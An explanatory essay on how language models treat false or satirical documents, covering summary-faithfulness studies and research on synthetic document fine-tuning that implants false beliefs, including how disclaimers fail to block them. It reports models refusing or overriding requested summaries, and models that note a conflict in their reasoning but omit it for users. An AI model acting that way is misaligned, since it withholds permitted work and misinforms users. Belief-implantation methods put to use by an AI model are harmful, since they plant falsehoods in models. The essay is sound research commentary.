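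The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed Gemini 3 real news articles to convince it of the year, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. The model answered that the articles were fabricated and pointed to supposed signs of this. Karpathy wrote that it seemed to suspect him of "playing some elaborate joke on it". The events in the articles were probably more recent than the model's training data, so a conflict with what it had learned was weak evidence that they were fictional. The articles could not easily have persuaded the model, because it treated each new piece of evidence as part of the trick.

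### Whether Claude was right to be suspicious

Gemini was wrong about the newsletter and the articles. Claude's suspicion is harder to criticise, because every study in FaithConflict was invented, even those with true conclusions. A perfect judge of sincerity would have flagged all 1,880 documents. By that standard, Claude did better on the agreeing documents after reasoning, when it recast 30.9% of them, than in the direct test, when it took nearly all of them at face value. The scoring counts this change as a loss of faithfulness.

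Claude was also much less suspicious of real posts. Zahraei and colleagues gave an earlier version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. It recast 6.4% of them when it answered directly and 4.9% when it reasoned first. These figures should have been far higher if a false claim were enough to make Claude call a text fiction. The comparison is loose because the posts averaged only 38 words and the model was different, but it suggests that Claude was reacting to the artificiality of the reports as well as to their claims.

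However, suspicion does not prevent a model from doing the task. In another version of the experiment, the models had to classify each document as supporting its own main claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The correct answer is "supports" even if the document is a forgery, and choosing it does not endorse the claim. Claude's gap was still 37.2 points. When the task was to copy out the document's conclusion, the gap was 45.4 points, the largest that Zahraei and colleagues found for any model in any test. Here Claude's assessment of the source clearly affected its report of what the source contained.

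They describe such failures as silent, which is accurate for GPT-4o's reversal of the report on same-sex parents but less so for Claude. In the direct test, Claude was unfaithful to 33.3% of the opposing documents, but more than half of those cases were refusals, which readers would notice. Claude's summary of the anti-Muslim report was also openly disapproving.

That summary doesn't separate what the document states from what Claude thinks of it, and it presents fabrication as an established fact although Claude had not looked anything up. *Not Wrong, But Untrue (2025)* describes a similar problem in models that answered questions about documents for journalists. The models added confident statements about a document's purpose, its audience or a speaker's intentions that had no basis in the text.

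The suspicion was mostly justified. Claude's main mistake was to give a verdict instead of the requested summary, and to state it with more certainty than Claude had.

### Reporting a dangerous claim

Zahraei and colleagues apply their argument only when a user asks what a source says. They agree that a model should intervene if somebody asks whether to drink bleach. But a doctor who asks for a patient's symptoms from a set of notes needs the ones the patient reported, even if they make no medical sense. A lawyer needs to know what a false statement says to challenge it. If the model corrects the text without saying so, neither can evaluate the source or even find out that it contains an error.

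On the other hand, a faithful summary can make a dangerous falsehood more convincing, because it is shorter than the original, it sounds neutral, and people can share it without the document. The search answers about rocks and roundabouts repeated claims without the clues to where they came from. A one-sentence summary saying that a major study recommends putting infants to sleep on their stomachs could cause harm if a parent saw it.

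Many models are not suspicious enough of serious-looking reports. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took reports of real medical trials and replaced the treatment with things such as a made-up word, heroin, mustard gas or a bowling ball. They then asked nine models, none of them from Anthropic, how the supposed treatment compared with the alternative. Given the altered reports, the models answered much as they had for the real treatments, usually without any caveat.

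A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped little, making each model choose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. One model assumed that a report of a trial of SIM cards was genuine and suggested that the term might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. Claude had instead treated an unlikely claim as a sign that the report was not genuine.

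Mo and colleagues conclude that models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness, and Zahraei and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They disagree partly because they tested different tasks. An answer about which treatment works better is a conclusion that somebody might act on, while a summary only has to report what a document says. But a person who asks for a summary may also intend to act on it, and the model often can't tell.

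An open disclaimer works in both situations. In one of the FaithConflict answers, a model wrote that the document claims a major international study has proved that the MMR vaccine causes autism, then added in brackets that "this contradicts established scientific evidence". The reader learns what the document says and that it is wrong. A model that suspects a forgery or a parody could also say so, explain why and how unsure it is, and leave the reader to check.

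Zahraei and colleagues count such answers as faithful, but they were rare. Claude gave them for 2.1% of opposing documents in the direct test and 0.2% when it reasoned first. Gemma-3 27B, a much smaller model from Google, gave them for 24.4% of the opposing safety documents, so current models are well able to answer in this format.

The scoring may undercount good answers of this kind, because it treats phrases like "according to the document" as weakening the claim. In a summary of a doubtful source, that phrase is accurate. An answer that attributed the claim to the document but added no separate note could fail, even though it did not change what the document said.

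Prompts can also suppress disclaimers by accident. When Zahraei and colleagues told the models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement, faithfulness to opposing documents rose from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude and from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o. But Gemma-3 12B had often used disclaimers when summarising documents that contained social stereotypes. The new instruction ruled these out, and the model's faithfulness on those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A better instruction would ask for the document's claim first and any doubts separately, but the researchers did not test one.

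Newer models still differ in how they handle documents that support wrong answers. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models such documents on questions in health, psychology and economics, after checking that the models normally answered the questions correctly. The models had to use the documents in a task, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the document looked authoritative, and was less likely to point out the error when it did comply.

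In a simpler multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Luo and colleagues also had the models rate how plausible each document was. In the tasks, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are least likely to question without help.

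## Training on documents marked as false

When a model summarises a document, the prompt contains the text and any notice that it is satire. After training on the same document, a model retains only the changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and those changes may reflect the document's claim but not the notice.

### How researchers implant a false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model to treat an invented claim as true. Safety researchers use it, for example, to see how a model behaves when it is wrong about its own situation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply such claims take hold.

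The researchers began with a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific examples, and wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an existing chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text word by word.

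Three tests measured the depth of the resulting belief. The first checked whether the model used the claim in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second checked whether it kept the claim when another model argued against it or a prompt warned that it had just learned something false. The third checked whether its internal activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. "Belief" here means only that a model passes such tests.

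The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. One plausible claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, when in fact they had rejected the change. After training, the model defended the false result through several rounds of debate, citing turnout in rural counties. A model given the same claim only in its prompt also often used it in related tasks, but tended to give it up when challenged.

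Belief in absurd claims was less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. How likely a model considered a false claim before training was a fairly good predictor of how well the training worked (r² was near 0.6 on most measures).

The model's activations showed a similar pattern. Ordinary "truth probes", simple classifiers that read these activations, labelled most implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a mixture of implanted and genuine facts, identified most of the false ones. It missed all five claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then. But the probe may have detected a difference in wording rather than disbelief, since the synthetic documents used words like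 "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do.

Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, barely changed the beliefs of Qwen3-32B, and larger models held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. A simulated web search that returned the true account corrected the false beliefs much more effectively than argument did. However, a search that returned the false account also led the original model to accept it, so the result shows deference to search results more than an ability to recover the truth.

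### What the warnings did

Slocum and colleagues then put warnings in the training documents. The plainest was a sentence at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A more conspicuous version read "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan". The longest was a preamble that summarised the false account and identified the untrue parts.

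They also told the model to pretend that the false account was true. In one version, they put this instruction at the top of each document. In another, they trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that set out the false account, called it false and added "you must pretend as if these facts are true". They removed this prompt before testing the model.

| Marker during training | Belief in absurd claims | Belief in more plausible claims |
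|---|---|---|
| One-sentence disclaimer | Reduced | Little or no change |
| "Makebelievistan" notice | Reduced | Little or no change |
| Preamble naming the false parts | Reduced | Little or no change |
| Disclaimer inside a conversation | Reduced | Little or no change |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Prevented | Reduced on the hardest test |
| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | Prevented | Prevented |

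The hardest test showed the model the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely.

The preamble's failure is the most surprising result, because the preamble specified exactly what was wrong. When Slocum and colleagues asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. A model can therefore read a label correctly without taking it into account when learning from the labelled text.

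The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic even without a warning, often nearly as synthetic as the ones with a warning, but it still absorbed their claims. Replacing the invented experts with famous ones, or removing all names and institutions, made no clear difference either. It mattered more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

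Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before using SDF to implant the false claims. The method worked just as well as it did without this step.

### Why a label might fail

One possible reason is the training objective. The model learns to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(next word | label and all earlier words)

Suppose a document has a warning at the top and later gives the baking temperature as 450°F. If training raises the probability of "450" at that point from 0.01 to 0.50, the loss falls by log 50, or about 3.9. The model can get this reduction by making "450" more likely everywhere or only after the warning. Both changes lower the loss on the labelled documents equally. The first would raise the loss only on pages that give the usual temperature without a warning, and a random sample of the web probably contains few of those.

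Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that during training the models either do not use their ability to spot false documents, or recognise the falsehood and absorb the claim anyway. Their experiments do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

One part of the method does show that a model can learn something from a label, though the label affected when models mentioned a false claim much more than whether they believed it. In the standard recipe, every synthetic document begins with a short, meaningless tag, which the model is given as input but is not trained to produce. Models trained this way brought up the false claim less often in unrelated conversations, but still stated it when asked about the subject.

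Slocum and colleagues propose that the instruction to pretend worked because it made the model adopt a role, so that training changed the role instead of the model's ordinary beliefs. This is a conjecture, since they did not examine these models' internals to test it. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt contained the whole false account, so the model could copy answers from it and stored less of the account during training. Copying can't be the full explanation, because the preamble also summarised the false account and did not stop the model from believing the plausible false claims, although that preamble was in documents rather than conversations. Training on conversations that include the false account without an instruction to pretend would help to separate the two explanations.

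Training can make a model's belief in a claim depend on a label under some conditions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. They compared three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. At all three, the model learned to act on a false fact when it was in the tag. At the lowest rate, training did not change the model's belief in the fact without the tag, but at the two higher rates the model came to believe the fact without the tag too.

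The size of the training steps may therefore affect whether a label stays effective. But this tag had the opposite purpose to a warning, because Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to accept whatever fact the tag contained. They included some true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on 86% of new false facts in simple questions without mentioning the tag, up from 9% before training. It had learned a general rule about the tag, which suggests that a model might also learn a general rule about warnings if the training data made such a rule useful.

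### Labels that predict other text

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and questions about them. For example, the training data might include a definition of "xyz" as Cleopatra and a separate question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

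Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the second never did. In a second round of training, the model saw new definitions with both strings but no questions about them. It learned more from the definitions with the reliable string, although nothing in the second round showed which string was reliable. The difference was larger when the strings had more consistently predicted whether definitions agreed with the answers in the first round.

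The effect was small, and the model still partly absorbed definitions that had been wrong every time. In one test it also did better on definitions with a new string than on those with the reliable string, which the researchers could not explain. Still, the experiment had something the documents with disclaimers lacked, which was evidence in other documents that the marked claims were wrong. The word "false" had its ordinary English meaning in the disclaimers, but without that evidence, heeding the warning did not help the model predict anything.

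### Damage to the line between fact and fiction

A model trained on false documents may also become worse at recognising them. After training, Slocum and colleagues' models rated synthetic documents on the subject they had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had. For the Kansas vote and one other plausible claim, the trained models rated these documents as more realistic than genuine web pages. Such a model would do poorly at filtering out fake documents on that subject.

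The damage can extend to subjects the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on synthetic documents about the behaviour of invented AI systems, then had them complete sentences of the form "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is". Qwen3-14B's probability for "real" rose from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, the android manufacturer in *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%.

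The probability a model gives a word in a forced choice between two doesn't show whether it would tell a user that Harry Potter exists. Probes of the model's activations also gave a different result, with real things scoring as less real than before and invented things changing little. By both measures, the model separated real things from invented ones less clearly.

The short tag at the start of each document cut the average probability that the model assigned to known fictional things being real from 52% to 26%, but it also weakened the behaviour that the researchers were trying to teach. Another remedy was to train an earlier version of the model, from before it had learned to act as a chat assistant, and add the resulting weight changes to the finished model. This lowered the probability for Harry Potter to 25%. Some of the damage therefore comes from training a finished chat model on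 documents, which is not how models are normally trained on satire.

Models also don't always act on claims they have absorbed. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes models that recalled implanted facts when asked but ignored them in later tasks. The researchers got better results by leaving out the tag and the ordinary web pages, and by writing documents that resembled the task. Their usual training set had about 9,600 documents, but roughly as much text in total as Slocum and colleagues'.

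### From implanted facts to ordinary satire

SDF exposes a model to a false claim far more intensively than ordinary training exposes it to a joke. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and absurd claims needed more. Half of the documents in the standard mix supported the same claim. The experiments' 20 million tokens of false documents would be one part in 500,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set, and a single satirical article would be far less.

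Satirical articles also don't support each other the way these documents did. The Onion's report on eating rocks has no companion textbooks or government leaflets that take its advice for granted, and a great deal of sincere writing about food contradicts it. The claim is absurd too, so a label should be more likely to work.

A plausible joke that many sites copy is a more serious risk. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant, they could use far fewer documents, repeated many times, without weakening the model's belief in the more plausible claims. More varied documents made little difference to its answers to direct questions, but greatly improved its use of a claim in indirect reasoning. Enough copies of the story about Cwmbran's roundabouts might therefore teach a model to repeat the record when asked, though it might be less likely to use the record when estimating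 the town's road-maintenance costs. Few other pages would contradict the story, and a notice on the original might not help even if every copy kept it. The statements in the bixonimania papers that they were made up resemble the disclaimers that failed, but two blog posts and two preprints are far fewer documents than these experiments needed.

A model can learn that a character is fictional even when the web contains a great deal of consistent writing about him. Before the extra training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter only a 1% chance of being real. One likely reason is that many other pages discuss the author, the novels and the actors, and knowing that he is fictional helps a model predict them. The information that he is fictional is therefore more like the useful labels in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment than like a warning at the top of a page.

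Researchers could test this by adding satire about an invented town to an otherwise ordinary training set and varying the number of copies. In one version, each article would carry a satire notice. In another, the articles would have no notice, but separate pages would discuss the satirist and explain the jokes. If the explanation for Harry Potter is right, the model trained with the separate pages should be less likely to repeat the satire as fact than the one trained with the notices.
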